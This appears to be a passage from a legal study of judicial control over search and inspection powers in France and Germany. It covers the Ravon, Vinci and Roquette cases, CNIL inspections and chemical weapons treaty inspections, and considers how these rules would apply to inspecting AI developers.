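The Council examined these words in its decision of 11 March 2022 (2021-980 QPC). A judge in Lyon had authorised tax officials to visit the premises of a group of companies in January 2021. The companies argued that officials could use one order to take data, including third parties' data, from places the judge had never considered. They said this infringed the right to private life and the inviolability of the home.

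The Council considered only the right to private life. It did not accept that officials enter a second "home" when they open a remote file, and it found that parliament had struck a fair balance. Officials can seize remote files only during a visit that a judge has authorised on suspicion of specified kinds of fraud. They may take other people's documents only if these relate to the suspected fraud. The judge can stop the operation at any time, and anyone with an interest in a document can challenge its seizure, even if officials took it from somebody else's office.

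The companies had also complained that officials could take data from foreign servers without regard to France's international commitments. The Cour de cassation refused to refer this question, because a conflict between a French statute and a treaty is not a constitutional matter in France. A firm can still raise such a conflict in the ordinary courts. Because Jones Day got its Belgian files back, a firm with servers abroad may find Germany more favourable than France.

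Documents must relate to the suspicion, but this limit is not strict. In October 2021 the Cour de cassation held that a document need only be useful in part for proving the fraud. A model's weights would be very unlikely to meet this test in an ordinary tax case, while emails about how the group prices its services between countries would easily meet it.

How much of an AI developer's data officials can search therefore depends less on the size of its Paris office than on what the staff there can access. A branch with a dozen employees may have access to the entire group's code, test records and internal messages, and a single order for that address would let officials look for relevant documents in all of them. Restricting each employee's access to what the job requires would reduce what officials could search, but moving the servers to another country would not.

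## Ravon v France and the reforms that followed

Until 2008, a French firm could appeal against a judge's order authorising a tax search only on points of law, and could challenge the officials' conduct only if the search led to a tax bill or a prosecution. Jean-Maurice Ravon, a businessman in Marseille, faced neither, so no French court with jurisdiction ever ruled on whether officials had searched his homes and companies lawfully. His complaint to the European Court of Human Rights led France to rewrite its search procedures, first for tax and then for many other fields.

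### Two orders with the same spelling mistakes

The facts come from the French text of the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Affaire Ravon et autres c. France* (2008). Mr Ravon controlled a consulting company, TMR International Consultant, and a property company, SCI Rue du Cherche-Midi 66. The tax authority suspected the companies of evading corporation tax and VAT, and on 3 July 2000 it applied to courts in Marseille and Paris for search orders. The presidents of both courts signed the orders that day. The next day, officials searched the companies' premises and Mr Ravon's homes in both cities and took documents away.

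Mr Ravon's side later compared the orders. Two judges, several hundred kilometres apart, had signed texts with the same wording, typeface and mistakes in typing, grammar and spelling, although the authority had attached 240 pages of evidence to its applications. This is strong evidence that the authority writes the orders and the judges sign them. But the applicants first raised it in April 2006, years after the six-month time limit for complaints to Strasbourg, and the court rejected it as too late.

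### A complaint that no judge could hear

Mr Ravon and his companies asked both presidents to annul the searches because of irregularities in the way officials had carried them out. Since 1988 the Cour de cassation had allowed the judge who authorised a search to review its conduct afterwards, but it reversed this in November 1999 in two cases about a comparable statute. It held that the judge's task ends when officials hand over copies of their record and inventory, and that any later complaint belongs before the court that hears proceedings based on the seized documents.

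The president in Paris therefore refused to consider the application, but the president in Marseille considered it and found nothing wrong. On 11 December 2002 the Cour de cassation upheld the refusal in Paris and quashed the decision in Marseille, as the president there had no power to consider the application.

That left the tax and criminal courts. The authority audited the consulting company and Mr Ravon personally, and told them in December 2001 and February 2003 that it would not reassess their taxes. It never audited the property company. Without a reassessment, they had nothing to challenge in a tax court, and nobody prosecuted Mr Ravon.

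The result was perverse. A taxpayer whose papers revealed fraud could contest the search in the proceedings that followed, while a taxpayer whose papers revealed nothing could not contest it at all. (The Constitutional Council objected to the same gap in 2014, in the case of the transport company near Besançon.)

### Why the existing remedies were not enough

In its judgment of 21 February 2008, the Strasbourg court first had to decide whether to apply Article 6 of the Convention or the less strict general right to a remedy in Article 13. Article 6 guarantees access to a court in disputes about "civil" rights, and the French government argued that it does not cover tax disputes. The court agreed that it generally does not, but held that this dispute concerned respect for the home, which is plainly a civil right, and therefore applied Article 6.

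The court then set the test that French law has had to meet ever since. People whose premises officials search must be able to obtain effective judicial review, on the facts as well as the law, of the decision to search and of what officials did under it. If the search was unlawful, the remedy must prevent it or, if it has already happened, provide appropriate redress.

An appeal on points of law does not meet this test because the Cour de cassation does not re-examine facts. A firm that objects to a search order usually wants to argue that the evidence did not support the suspicion, which is mostly a question of fact.

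The government's best argument was that a judge had already examined the evidence before authorising the search. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that this helps to protect the home under Article 8, as it had held in an earlier French tax case, *Keslassy* (2002). But the firm does not know about the application and cannot oppose it, so the procedure does not give the firm access to a court. This distinction seems right to me, and it was also convenient for France, which could go on authorising searches in secret as long as it let the firm argue its case afterwards.

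Supervision during the visit was inadequate for two reasons. The judge who can stop a visit is the one who authorised it, so the supervision is not an independent review of the authorisation. The court also found the firm's access to that judge more theoretical than real. Officials did not have to tell the firm that it could contact the judge, and in this case neither they nor the orders gave the judge's contact details. The law at the time did not provide for a lawyer, or even require anyone from the firm to attend. According to the applicants, nobody represented the property company when officials searched its premises.

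Finally, the government pointed to actions for damages. It cited a case in which a landlord had entered a tenant's home without permission, and the state's liability for serious damage caused during searches. A court hearing such a claim may award compensation for a broken door, but it does not review whether the judge should have authorised the search.

Mr Ravon asked for 80,000 euros for non-pecuniary damage, and the court awarded him 5,000. It awarded his companies nothing for such damage because it considered the finding of a violation sufficient for them.

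### The appeal and the challenge to the visit

The Ravon judgment became final on 21 May 2008, and by 11 June a bill before the Assemblée nationale already contained the new appeal (*Modernisation de l'économie*, 2008). The provision became article 164 of the law of 4 August 2008, which rewrote article L. 16 B of the tax procedure code.

The Conseil constitutionnel (2010) reproduces the new text in full. It contains two remedies, both before the first president of the court of appeal:

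- An appeal against the order, within fifteen days of the date on which the firm received it. The firm can argue that the evidence did not justify a search.
- A challenge to the conduct of the visit, within fifteen days of receiving the record or the inventory. The firm can argue, for example, that officials took documents the order did not cover.

After either ruling, the firm has another fifteen days to appeal to the Cour de cassation on points of law.

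The time limits are short for a firm whose files have just been seized, although the firm is excused from some formalities. The lower court must send its file to the court of appeal without delay, and the parties can consult it there. This access may be the most useful change, because a firm can hardly dispute a suspicion without seeing the evidence for it. The tax authority must also send the suspected fraudster a copy of the record if the search took place somewhere else, such as at an accountant's office.

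*Ordonnance no 2008-1161 du 13 novembre 2008* (Journal officiel, 2008) made a similar change for competition visits. An ordinance is a text with the force of statute that the government issues with parliament's permission. Previously, the judge who had authorised a competition visit also heard complaints about its conduct. Now the first president hears complaints about both the authorisation and the conduct of a visit, and the firm has only ten days to bring them.

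Neither remedy automatically suspends the visit. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's commentary, automatic suspension would make a search useless, but the judge hearing the appeal can still order a suspension. This power is of little practical use because most visits last a day or two and end before the first president has begun to examine the appeal.

### What happens to the evidence

If a court sets aside a search order, everything officials did on the basis of it is also annulled, the Cour de cassation (2017) held. In that case, a first president had set aside an order as far as it concerned Jaccar Holdings, and had annulled the visit and the seizures too. The tax authority argued that the visit and its results had to stand because the company had appealed only against the order. The court rejected this argument, which would have made a successful appeal nearly worthless.

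The authority then cannot use the seized documents, although it may use evidence it obtained independently. This gives firms more protection than German law, which often lets officials use evidence from an unlawful search.

A successful challenge to the conduct of the visit may have a much smaller effect. In April 2013 the Cour de cassation held that a first president must annul the seizure of letters between a firm and its lawyer, because taking them violates their confidentiality even if nobody has read them. That November it added that the presence of such letters does not invalidate the seizure of the other files. The firm may therefore recover only a few messages from a mailbox of thousands.

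In competition cases, a 2021 ordinance (Journal officiel, 2021) keeps seized items in custody until a decision has become final. It also makes the competition authority or the economy minister the defendant when a firm challenges the visit.

But a court that annuls a seizure cannot make officials forget what they have read. Two construction companies raised this objection in the *Vinci* case, arguing that the competition authority has already formed its view of the firm by the time a court annuls the seizure, and that it can open a new case on its own initiative without explaining why. The government replied that the authority could not use the annulled documents as evidence in any proceedings. Both statements may well be true. The rule keeps the documents out of the file, but a firm would find it very difficult to prove that an official got the idea for a new case from one of them.

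### Old searches and the fear of an amnesty

After *Ravon*, many taxpayers hoped that the courts would annul all searches that had taken place before the reform, since nobody had had an effective appeal. Parliament gave these taxpayers a late appeal instead. According to the Conseil constitutionnel, Parliament wanted to keep the judgment from becoming an amnesty for people suspected of fraud.

The late appeal was available even to taxpayers who had already lost before the Cour de cassation. It covered searches since 1 January 2005 that had led to no audit, or to an audit without reassessment. It also covered audits still in progress and tax bills that the taxpayer could still contest, in which case the tax court had to wait for the first president's ruling. The tax authority had to write to the people concerned, who then had two months to appeal. If it did not write to them, no time limit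 applied.

Mr Ravon himself would probably not have qualified under the law. The search in his case took place in 2000 and led to no reassessment, and the law went back only to 2005 for searches of that kind.

A company called Arcalia did benefit from the reforms. Judges in Paris and Versailles had authorised searches against it on 30 April 2007, the day the tax authority applied for them, and the Cour de cassation rejected its appeal on 6 February 2008, two weeks before *Ravon*. Arcalia then complained to the Strasbourg court. In November 2008 the tax authority told Arcalia about the new remedy, and the company appealed the following January. In *Requête no 33088/08 présentée par SAS Arcalia contre la France* (2010), the Cour européenne des droits de l'homme struck out the complaint because a French court with full power to examine the facts was now dealing with the case.

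Arcalia had also complained that the judges signed too fast to have read the evidence. The Strasbourg court rejected this complaint too, because the court of appeal would examine the same evidence again. The appeal therefore partly makes up for weak scrutiny before the search, but only for firms that appeal and only after officials have searched their offices.

Some of the late appeals came many years after the search. In one competition case, officials searched a firm on 7 February 1994, and the firm obtained a review some fifteen years later through the 2008 ordinance. When it complained about the delay, the lower court subtracted the period from 1995 to 2008, reasoning that investigators should not suffer for events beyond their control (Cour de cassation, 2012). That is fair to the investigators, but a judge still had to assess the search long after most people would have forgotten the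 details.

### Paris approves the reform

The Constitutional Council examined the tax reform on 30 July 2010 (2010-19/27 QPC). The complainants were a married couple and several other taxpayers, including Webtel-GSM LLC, which seems from its name to have been foreign. The Council considered the company's complaint along with the others, which supports the view that French constitutional protection does not depend on nationality.

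The main objection was that the appeal does not suspend the search. The Conseil constitutionnel held that this rule is indispensable to an effective search and serves the fight against tax fraud, an aim of constitutional rank. It also noted that the order must state how to appeal and that a taxpayer who wins can have the search annulled. It therefore found no breach of the right to an effective remedy, which it derives from Article 16 of the Declaration of 1789.

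The Conseil constitutionnel also approved the late appeals. They took no right away from taxpayers, who had hoped for automatic annulment but had never been entitled to it. A year later, *Décision n° 2011-150 QPC du 13 juillet 2011* (2011) upheld a related rule that left some older searches without the new appeal. The people concerned could still contest the search before the courts hearing any prosecution based on it.

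The reform did little to make the judge easier to reach during a search. The law firm Soulier Avocats describes a competition visit in which officials seized a company's correspondence with its lawyers. The visit was far from over at 6.15 p.m. and ended at 12.25 a.m., so a judge who intervened the next day would have been too late. The first president annulled the operation because the company should have been able to contact the liberties judge without going through the police officer. On appeal, the Cour de cassation disagreed and held that only the officer may refer a problem to the judge. The company therefore depends on someone who is there to assist with the search.

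This has mattered less since 2008, because a firm can now bring the same complaint to the first president of the court of appeal after the search. It still matters for documents that are valuable because they are secret, and AI developers have many of these.

### Strasbourg finds the competition reform too narrow

The competition ordinance's rules for old cases were flawed because a firm could appeal to the Paris Court of Appeal against an earlier search order only if it was also appealing there against the competition authority's final decision. Colas Rail and Vecchietti used this route. A judge had authorised the search in June 2004, but the authority did not issue its decision on the alleged practices until 29 July 2009 (Cour de cassation, 2019). The companies therefore had to wait more than five years to contest the facts behind the order.

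On 21 December 2010 the European Court of Human Rights found violations of Article 6 in cases brought by the pay-television group Canal Plus and the gas supplier Primagaz. In both cases, the firm could use the new appeal only if the authority issued a decision, which might come years later or never, and the firm appealed against that decision. A firm that the authority investigated but took no action against would have no review, the same problem Mr Ravon had faced. The Court rejected Canal Plus's other claim, that the search itself violated Article 8.

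The French courts found a further fault in the same rules. Caveng (2011), in *The rules governing appeals against orders authorizing search and seizure operations*, describes three 2011 rulings in which the Cour de cassation quashed judgments of the Paris Court of Appeal. The Court of Appeal had decided, in the same case, both whether there had been enough suspicion for a search and whether the firm deserved its fine. It argued that it had looked only at what the judge knew when signing the order, in one instance in December 1998. The Cour de cassation considered that deciding both questions could raise reasonable doubts about the Court of Appeal's impartiality. Caveng writes that judges would have to be "both schizophrenic and amnesic" to separate the two. The solution was to give the appeals to different benches.

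These transitional problems disappeared as the old cases ended. The *Vinci* judgment matters more for searches today because it concerns how thorough the judge's review must be.

### The hospital contracts and the copied mailboxes

In October 2007 investigators suspected several construction companies of rigging bids to renovate public hospitals. A liberties judge in Paris authorised searches in an order with fifteen pages of reasons, and on 23 October officials searched Vinci Construction and GTM Génie Civil et Services. They copied many files and the complete mailboxes of some employees, including messages to and from lawyers.

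The companies asked a judge to annul the seizures or order the return of what officials should not have taken. The investigators said they did not object to returning correspondence with lawyers, though they played down how much there was. The judge still rejected all the companies' requests in September 2008, and the Cour de cassation upheld the decision in 2010.

In *Affaire Vinci Construction et GTM Génie Civil et Services c. France* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights did not condemn the copying of whole mailboxes as such. It found that investigators had tried to limit their search, and that an inventory of file names, types, origins and digital fingerprints was precise enough. It did not accept the companies' description of the seizures as "massive and indiscriminate".

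The court found that the judge's review after the search violated Article 8. The companies needed a thorough review because they could not see what officials were copying during the search or discuss whether they should take it. If a firm identifies specific documents and explains why they are irrelevant or confidential, the judge must examine them, decide whether keeping them is proportionate and order their return if it is not. For copied files, the firm must be able to obtain an assurance that officials have completely erased them. The judge in this case had recognised that there might be a lawyer's letter among the files but had checked only whether the seizure was formally in order. The court also found the same violation of Article 6 as in *Canal Plus*.

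The companies received 15,000 euros each towards their costs and nothing for the damage they claimed.

*Vinci* concerned the competition rules before the 2008 reform, so it does not show that the present rules are inadequate. The same court dismissed Janssen-Cilag's complaint about a search under the new rules because the company had been able to obtain an effective review. But the *Vinci* standard applies to a first president as much as to a liberties judge, so a right of appeal is not enough if the judge hearing it does not examine the files.

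Under this standard, the firm must also go through everything officials copied and identify the documents it wants back, which is a considerable burden with several hundred thousand messages and a ten-day time limit. Judge Zupančič, in a separate opinion that Judge De Gaetano joined, doubted whether officials can search a computer selectively, since no software yet existed that could determine in advance what they may extract. Eleven years later, language models can do much of that sorting, though somebody would still have to check the results. It is therefore harder for an authority to justify taking whole mailboxes and easier for a firm to draw up its list.

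### From customs to rockets

Article 164 also changed the search rules for customs and indirect taxes, and authorised the government to adapt other statutes by ordinance. Many French codes now contain a version of the same procedure.

The public health code goes further than the tax code on one point. Under *Article L1421-2-1 of the French Public Health Code*, French Business Law's English version of the statute, health inspectors must hand over a notice mentioning that the firm can ask the judge to suspend or stop the visit. They must also reproduce the entire article in the notice, so the occupier can consult the rules during the visit. Mr Ravon had complained about the lack of this information. The order must also give the times at which inspectors may come. As in tax cases, the firm has fifteen days for each remedy.

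The consumer code allows ten days to challenge the conduct of a visit. French Business Law's *Article L512-64* also lets people whom the seized documents implicate bring this challenge, even if officials never visited them. Their ten days start when they receive notice of the record and inventory. This would matter to an AI developer if officials found its contracts or emails at a customer's office.

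The judgment also disrupted the law on space operations. Parliament passed this law on 3 June 2008, more than three months after *Ravon*, but its article on inspections still followed the old pattern. That December, the member of parliament Warsmann (2008) asked the research minister in *Question écrite n° 37952* why the implementing decree had not appeared. The ministry answered that *Ravon* had called the article into question. The Conseil d'État, which advises on draft decrees, had therefore postponed its opinion from February to April 2009. On 1 April the government issued an ordinance with a new inspection procedure, and the decrees followed in June.

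A drafter of a French AI inspection law could therefore adapt existing provisions. Copying the tax article without the right of appeal would be a mistake, as would limiting that right to firms facing a penalty.

### Inspections that a firm may refuse

All these procedures involve a judge before officials enter. The Conseil d'État developed an alternative in two judgments of 6 November 2009, *Inter Confort* and *Pro Décor*, about inspections by the data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL). The CNIL had sanctioned two companies over their telephone marketing, using what its inspectors had found on the companies' premises.

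The inspectors did not have a judge's authorisation. The law already allowed the person in charge of the premises to object to a visit, in which case the CNIL had to go to a judge. But it did not require inspectors to mention this right, and they had not told the companies about it.

The Conseil d'État reasoned that Article 8 of the Convention protects business premises, and that the CNIL's powers were so broad, and the rules on them so imprecise, that a visit would be proportionate only if a judge had authorised it in advance. It considered a right to object an equivalent safeguard, because a firm can use it to insist on a judge's authorisation before anyone enters. But this works only if the firm knows about the right and has a real chance to use it. These companies did not, so the Conseil d'État annulled the sanctions.

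The argument resembles the Strasbourg court's criticism of the *Ravon* searches, in which nobody told the taxpayers that they could turn to a judge. One objection is that a manager with inspectors waiting at reception may not dare to refuse them. I find the reasoning acceptable for companies, which usually have somebody who can call a lawyer, as long as the notice is clear and refusal carries no penalty.

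In 2011 parliament wrote these requirements into the 1978 data protection act, where they are now part of article 19. Inspectors may enter business premises between six in the morning and nine in the evening, after informing the public prosecutor. They must tell the person in charge of private business premises about the right to object. If that person objects, the visit can go ahead only if the liberties judge at the local court authorises it. An implementing decree gives the judge 48 hours to decide.

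As an exception, the CNIL may ask the liberties judge to authorise a visit beforehand if the matter is urgent, if the facts behind the inspection are serious, or if someone might destroy or hide documents. The firm then learns of the visit when inspectors arrive, and it cannot object. It still has the protections of the reformed search procedures. It can have a lawyer present, ask the judge to stop the visit, and go before the first president to appeal against the order and challenge the visit.

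Opposing a visit is an offence only if a judge has authorised the visit, in which case a person who obstructs the inspectors this way risks a year in prison and a fine of 15,000 euros. Competition law is harsher, since it also punishes obstruction of inspections that no judge has authorised.

### Surprise, speed and protection

The visit and seizure clearly preserves surprise better than a CNIL inspection. Mr Ravon had no warning before officials arrived, and neither had the construction companies. CNIL inspectors can also come unannounced, but a firm that objects gains up to two days, and an AI developer needs only minutes to delete a log or move a model to another server. An inspector who expects this has to obtain the judge's authorisation first, so the authority must guess in advance which firms will cooperate. If it wrongly expects a firm to cooperate, it may find no evidence.

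The difference in speed is less obvious. If the firm agrees, the inspection can start at once and the authority does not have to prepare an application. Judicial authorisation need not take long either, judging by the cases in this section. Officials entered one day after applying in *Ravon*, three days after in *Arcalia* and twenty days after in *Vinci*. Most of the work comes before the application, when the authority collects enough evidence to justify its suspicion. The litigation after the search is slow. Arcalia's appeal was still pending in August 2010, more than three years after the search.

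A judge always rules on a visit and seizure, but the firm cannot influence that decision until officials have copied its files. A firm can object to a CNIL inspection before the visit, when a refusal can still keep its files private. If it agrees to the inspection, it gives up much of this protection. It can still challenge the inspection before the Conseil d'État if the CNIL later imposes a sanction, as Inter Confort did. If no sanction follows, the firm may be in a position similar to Mr Ravon's, although, unlike him, it could have refused.

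German law has no exact counterpart, since a Bavarian authority can enforce an inspection without going to a judge.

The CNIL, unlike tax and competition officials with a search order, may inspect a firm it does not suspect of anything. A regulator that wanted to examine AI models before anything had gone wrong would need a similar power, and the option of seeking prior authorisation if a developer seemed likely to destroy its records.

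## What foreign and international inspectors may do on German and French soil

The officials in all these procedures work for the state whose statute authorizes their entry. Officials from another state need the host state's permission, a rule that follows from the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1927 judgment in the *Lotus* case. The rule covers visits made with the company's consent as well as raids. An American investigator who interviews engineers in Munich for an American case is exercising American state power in Germany, even if the engineers agree to talk.

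A firm can therefore give up its own right to keep people out, but it cannot consent on behalf of Germany or France. French law also punishes some forms of cooperation. Under a 1968 statute, people who hand over economic, industrial or technical documents as evidence for foreign proceedings, without using the channels that treaties provide, risk six months in prison and a fine of 18,000 euros. In December 2007 the Cour de cassation upheld a 10,000-euro fine against a French lawyer who had sought information for a lawsuit in California.

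Foreign authorities can often avoid the limits on inspections in Germany and France by putting pressure on a company that does business in their own country, but this works only if the company has something to lose there. Volkswagen's American lawyers, for example, went through its files and interviewed its staff while US authorities were investigating the company.

### How each constitution lets others in

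The German constitution has three relevant provisions, and they differ in how much they allow.

- Article 59(2) requires parliament to approve important treaties by statute.
- Article 24(1) lets the Federation transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by statute.
- Article 23 allows such transfers to the EU, with the consent of the Bundesrat (the chamber of the federal states) and, if they change the constitution in substance, a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

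A treaty that parliament has approved under Article 59(2) of the Basic Law ranks as a federal statute, so it cannot displace Article 13. Jones Day's argument based on the 1954 treaty failed for the same reason. If Germany promised other states that inspectors could search companies without a judge's order, it would be bound under international law to do something its own officials could not lawfully do.

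Article 24(1) of the Basic Law lets Germany transfer powers to an international organisation, which can then act directly towards firms in Germany. In 1986 the Federal Constitutional Court decided that it would not review European Community acts against the Basic Law as long as the Community's own protection of fundamental rights remained broadly equivalent. A transfer can therefore displace the requirement for a judicial order in practice. By its wording, Article 24(1) covers only international organisations, so it does not provide a basis for inspections by American or British authorities.

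Treaties rank higher in France than in Germany. Article 53 of the French constitution requires parliament to authorise the ratification of treaties that concern international organisations or change statutes. Once France has ratified and published a treaty, Article 55 places it above statutes, provided the other side applies it too. Treaties still rank below the constitution, as the Conseil d'État held in 1998 and the Cour de cassation in 2000. Article 88-1 is the basis for France's membership of the EU.

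The main French safeguard applies before ratification. The Constitutional Council can examine a treaty at the request of the president, the prime minister, the president of either chamber of parliament or sixty members of one chamber. If it finds that the treaty conflicts with the constitution, France can ratify the treaty only after amending the constitution.

Two of these decisions are directly relevant to inspectors. In 1991 the Council accepted the Schengen rules that let foreign police pursue suspects across the border into France, noting that the officers could not make arrests or enter homes and other places closed to the public. In January 1999 it considered the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court and would have let its prosecutor take some investigative steps in France, such as interviewing witnesses, without French judicial authorities present. The Council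 held that this infringed the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty, even though the prosecutor could not use force. France had to amend its constitution that summer.

The 1999 decision suggests that the constitutionality of an inspection treaty may depend more on whether French officials are present than on what powers the inspectors have. A treaty that allowed foreign inspectors to question a firm's staff without French officials present might well require another constitutional amendment.

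### Officials who come along to help

In the least intrusive arrangement, the host country's officials conduct the visit under their own law and keep all the power. A foreign inspector attends, makes suggestions and perhaps reads documents.

Under EU competition law, a national authority can ask its counterpart in another member state to gather evidence there. If the French authority asks the German one to inspect a company in Germany, a 2018 directive lets French officials attend and actively assist under German supervision. Since the German authority is exercising its own power, the presence of French officials doesn't change the constitutional rules. A search needs an order from a German judge, and an inspection has to meet the conditions the Federal Constitutional Court set in 1971.

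Tax authorities cooperate in much the same way. Under the EU directive on administrative cooperation, officials from the requesting state may attend an enquiry in the host state and, if that state agrees, interview people and examine records. If the taxpayer refuses to cooperate with the visiting officials, the host authority treats this as a refusal towards its own. For joint audits, the directive also bars visiting officials from using powers they would lack at home.

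This arrangement raises hardly any constitutional difficulty, but it gives the visiting state no power that the host authority lacks. If German officials have no statutory right to see a company's files, the French officials accompanying them have no such right either.

### Commission inspectors and the judge in Lille

In competition cases, the European Commission has its own power to order a company, by formal decision, to submit to an inspection. Its officials may then enter the premises, examine and copy business records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. In 2008 the Commission fined E.ON Energie 38 million euros because someone had tampered with a seal inspectors had placed on a door in its Munich offices.

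The Commission has no police force. If a company resists an inspection, national authorities must help the inspectors get in, and national law may require those authorities to get a judge's approval first. In *Roquette Frères* (22 October 2002), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much that judge may examine.

In September 1998 the European Commission ordered an inspection of Roquette Frères, a French starch producer, because it suspected a cartel. It asked France for help in case the company resisted. French officials applied to the president of the court in Lille, who authorised the visit the same day, and the inspection took place two days later. Roquette cooperated under protest and then challenged the order before the Cour de cassation.

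French law required the judge in Lille to verify concretely that the application was well founded, and the file contained no evidence against Roquette. But under *Hoechst*, national judges could not substitute their own view for the Commission's on whether an inspection was necessary. The Cour de cassation therefore asked the Court of Justice whether *Hoechst* still held after *Niemietz*.

Under the resulting compromise, the national judge must check that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor disproportionate to the subject of the inspection. The judge may not demand the evidence in the Commission's file or rule on whether the inspection is needed. But the Commission must explain what infringement it suspects, how it thinks the company is involved, what its inspectors are looking for and, in some detail, why it has serious grounds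 for suspicion. If the explanation is inadequate, the judge must ask for more before refusing to authorise the measures. Only the EU courts can review the Commission's decision itself. The EU wrote these rules into its new competition regulation that December.

National judges asked to authorise a Commission inspection review a description of the evidence rather than the evidence itself. This arguably makes their review a formality, since any competent authority can describe its suspicions convincingly. The argument for this limit is that judges in twenty-seven member states would otherwise decide which companies the Commission can investigate. That argument has some force as long as the EU courts conduct a real review afterwards, which they sometimes do. In March 2023 the Court of Justice annulled inspection decisions against French supermarket groups because the Commission had not properly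 recorded the interviews on which it based its suspicions.

If a company does not resist, a Commission inspection may go ahead without a judge's prior approval. Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, complained about this after inspections in 2011, but the Court of Justice held in 2015 that a full review afterwards was enough. Deutsche Bahn still won in part, because the Commission had told its officials about a separate suspicion before they entered. German officials looking for the same documents would have needed a judge's order under Article 13(2), so the transfer of powers to the EU has weakened the protection of companies in Germany.

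### Chemical weapons inspectors

Treaty inspectors have a right to visit that does not depend on the host authority's goodwill, but they usually cannot give a firm orders. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which now has 193 member states, is the most developed example because it applies extensively to private industry.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carry out routine inspections at plants that make or use certain listed chemicals, or that make large quantities of other organic chemicals. A member state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can also request a challenge inspection, which can take place anywhere. IRSN (2013), an information sheet from France's institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety, describes challenge inspections as the last stage of the verification system. No state is known to have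 requested one.

Routine inspections are common by comparison. For much of the past decade, the OPCW has planned 241 industry inspections a year worldwide. The treaty allows at most two inspections a year at each plant working with chemicals on the second of its three lists. For each of the two lower-risk categories, it allows at most two a year per site and twenty per country. In Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2023), the German government gives no figure for Germany but counts it among the most frequently inspected members because of its large chemical industry.

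### Germany: the inspectors ask and the escort orders

Germany approved the Convention in one statute and regulated firms' duties in another, the implementing act of 2 August 1994 (*Ausführungsgesetz zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen*, or CWÜAG). The government explained the act's design in *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 13. Januar 1993* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1994).

The German government expressly denied that the bill transfers sovereign power to the inspection team, although the bill lists things the team "is authorised" to do. The Convention gives the inspectors no sovereign rights, so they can use their powers only through orders from the leader of a German escort team, and the firm can challenge those orders under German law. Approval under Article 59(2) was therefore enough, and the inspection legally remains an act of the German state to which Article 13 applies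 in full.

A second German bill, on another treaty (apparently the nuclear test ban), is more explicit. The text before the Bundestag allows inspectors to enter business premises only after a corresponding order.

Since 2024 an escort team has had to attend every inspection in Germany under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The *Gesetz zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024) assigns routine inspections to the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control. In a challenge inspection, that office escorts the inspectors if the Foreign Office decides the focus is civilian, and the armed forces' verification centre escorts them if the Foreign Office decides it is military.

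In a routine inspection, the firm must help the team and let it enter non-residential rooms during business hours, question staff, read records and analyse samples. For the more dangerous chemicals, the firm must produce its records for the current year and the previous three within three hours of the team's arrival. Staff may refuse to give answers that would expose them or close relatives to prosecution.

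The 2024 act extended these duties from the holder of the premises to the operator of the plant, so that the two cannot avoid an inspection through a contract between them. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, because the company that trains models in a data centre often does not own it.

The bill named Article 13 as restricted only for the team's additional powers in a challenge inspection. These are to enter business premises outside business hours, to enter homes to prevent urgent dangers, and to search. The bill did not name the article for ordinary entry during business hours, evidently because the drafters relied on the 1971 theory that such a visit does not interfere with the right at all.

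According to the explanatory notes, a suspected breach of the Convention is enough to establish an urgent danger if the team needs to enter to carry out a challenge inspection. This generous reading of paragraph 7 is plausible for nerve gas, but a government could not simply apply it to every suspected breach of a treaty on AI.

A search needs an order from the regional court of the district. (The notes cite Article 19(2) of the Basic Law for the judge's role, presumably a slip for Article 13(2).) Facts must justify the assumption that the search will produce evidence of a breach of the treaty's central provisions. In urgent cases the escort leader can order the search instead, but this exception would be hard to rely on because a challenge inspection comes with at least twelve hours' notice and the treaty gives the host state several days to arrange access. The constitutional judges would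 expect officials to have contacted a judge in that time.

Routine inspections are harder to distinguish from searches. One aim is to confirm that a plant contains no undeclared chemicals from the most dangerous list. An inspector who takes samples for that purpose is, in a sense, looking for something a guilty firm would hide. This is probably still an inspection, as with the food inspector in the bakery, unless the team insists on opening a particular locked store because of a tip-off.

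When a firm refuses a routine inspection, the escort leader orders it to admit the team. Under the bill, an objection or lawsuit does not suspend the order, because a delay could defeat the inspection or affect its result. The firm also risks a fine of up to 20,000 euros, a small sum for a large company. Until 2024, a refusal that could seriously endanger Germany's foreign relations was a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The government dropped the offence as disproportionate, saying that it expected no resistance and that the police could overcome any. No judge is involved unless the visit becomes a search or the firm goes to court.

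Germany is liable for damage the inspectors cause, and since 2024 that liability has expressly covered breaches of confidentiality by OPCW staff. The government reported in the 2023 bill that it knew of no damage from such a breach since the Convention entered into force, but a firm whose trade secrets leaked might never find out how.

### France: the judge checks the mandate

France implemented the Convention through a law of 17 June 1998. The government repealed that law in December 2004 and moved its provisions into the defence code, according to a note to IRSN's *Arrêté du 13 novembre 2001 modifié* (2001). IRSN's *Code de la défense partie législative* (2023) reprints the articles as they stood in December 2012.

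The French administration appoints an escort team for each inspection. The team meets the inspectors at the border and stays with them until they leave France. Its leader represents the state to both the inspectors and the firm. Under Ineris' *Décret du 27 janvier 1999* (1999), since absorbed into the code, the industry ministry escorted some of these inspections.

The escorts check the inspectors' equipment at the border. The firm or an escort normally takes the photographs and samples the inspectors ask for. An escort attends every interview with staff and can object to a question, in which case the employee must not answer until the leader has decided. This close control would probably have satisfied the Constitutional Council's concern about the Rome Statute.

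Before a challenge inspection on private premises can begin, the escorts need permission from the president of the local court or a judge acting for the president. The judge, who must decide immediately, names each member of the team in the order and appoints a police officer to attend. The firm receives a copy of the order when the inspectors arrive.

This procedure resembles a tax search, but here the judge checks that an inspection mandate exists, that the inspectors and escorts are properly accredited and that the request complies with the Convention. The articles do not require evidence that the firm has done anything wrong. A judge who finds that the request does not comply must inform the administration at once.

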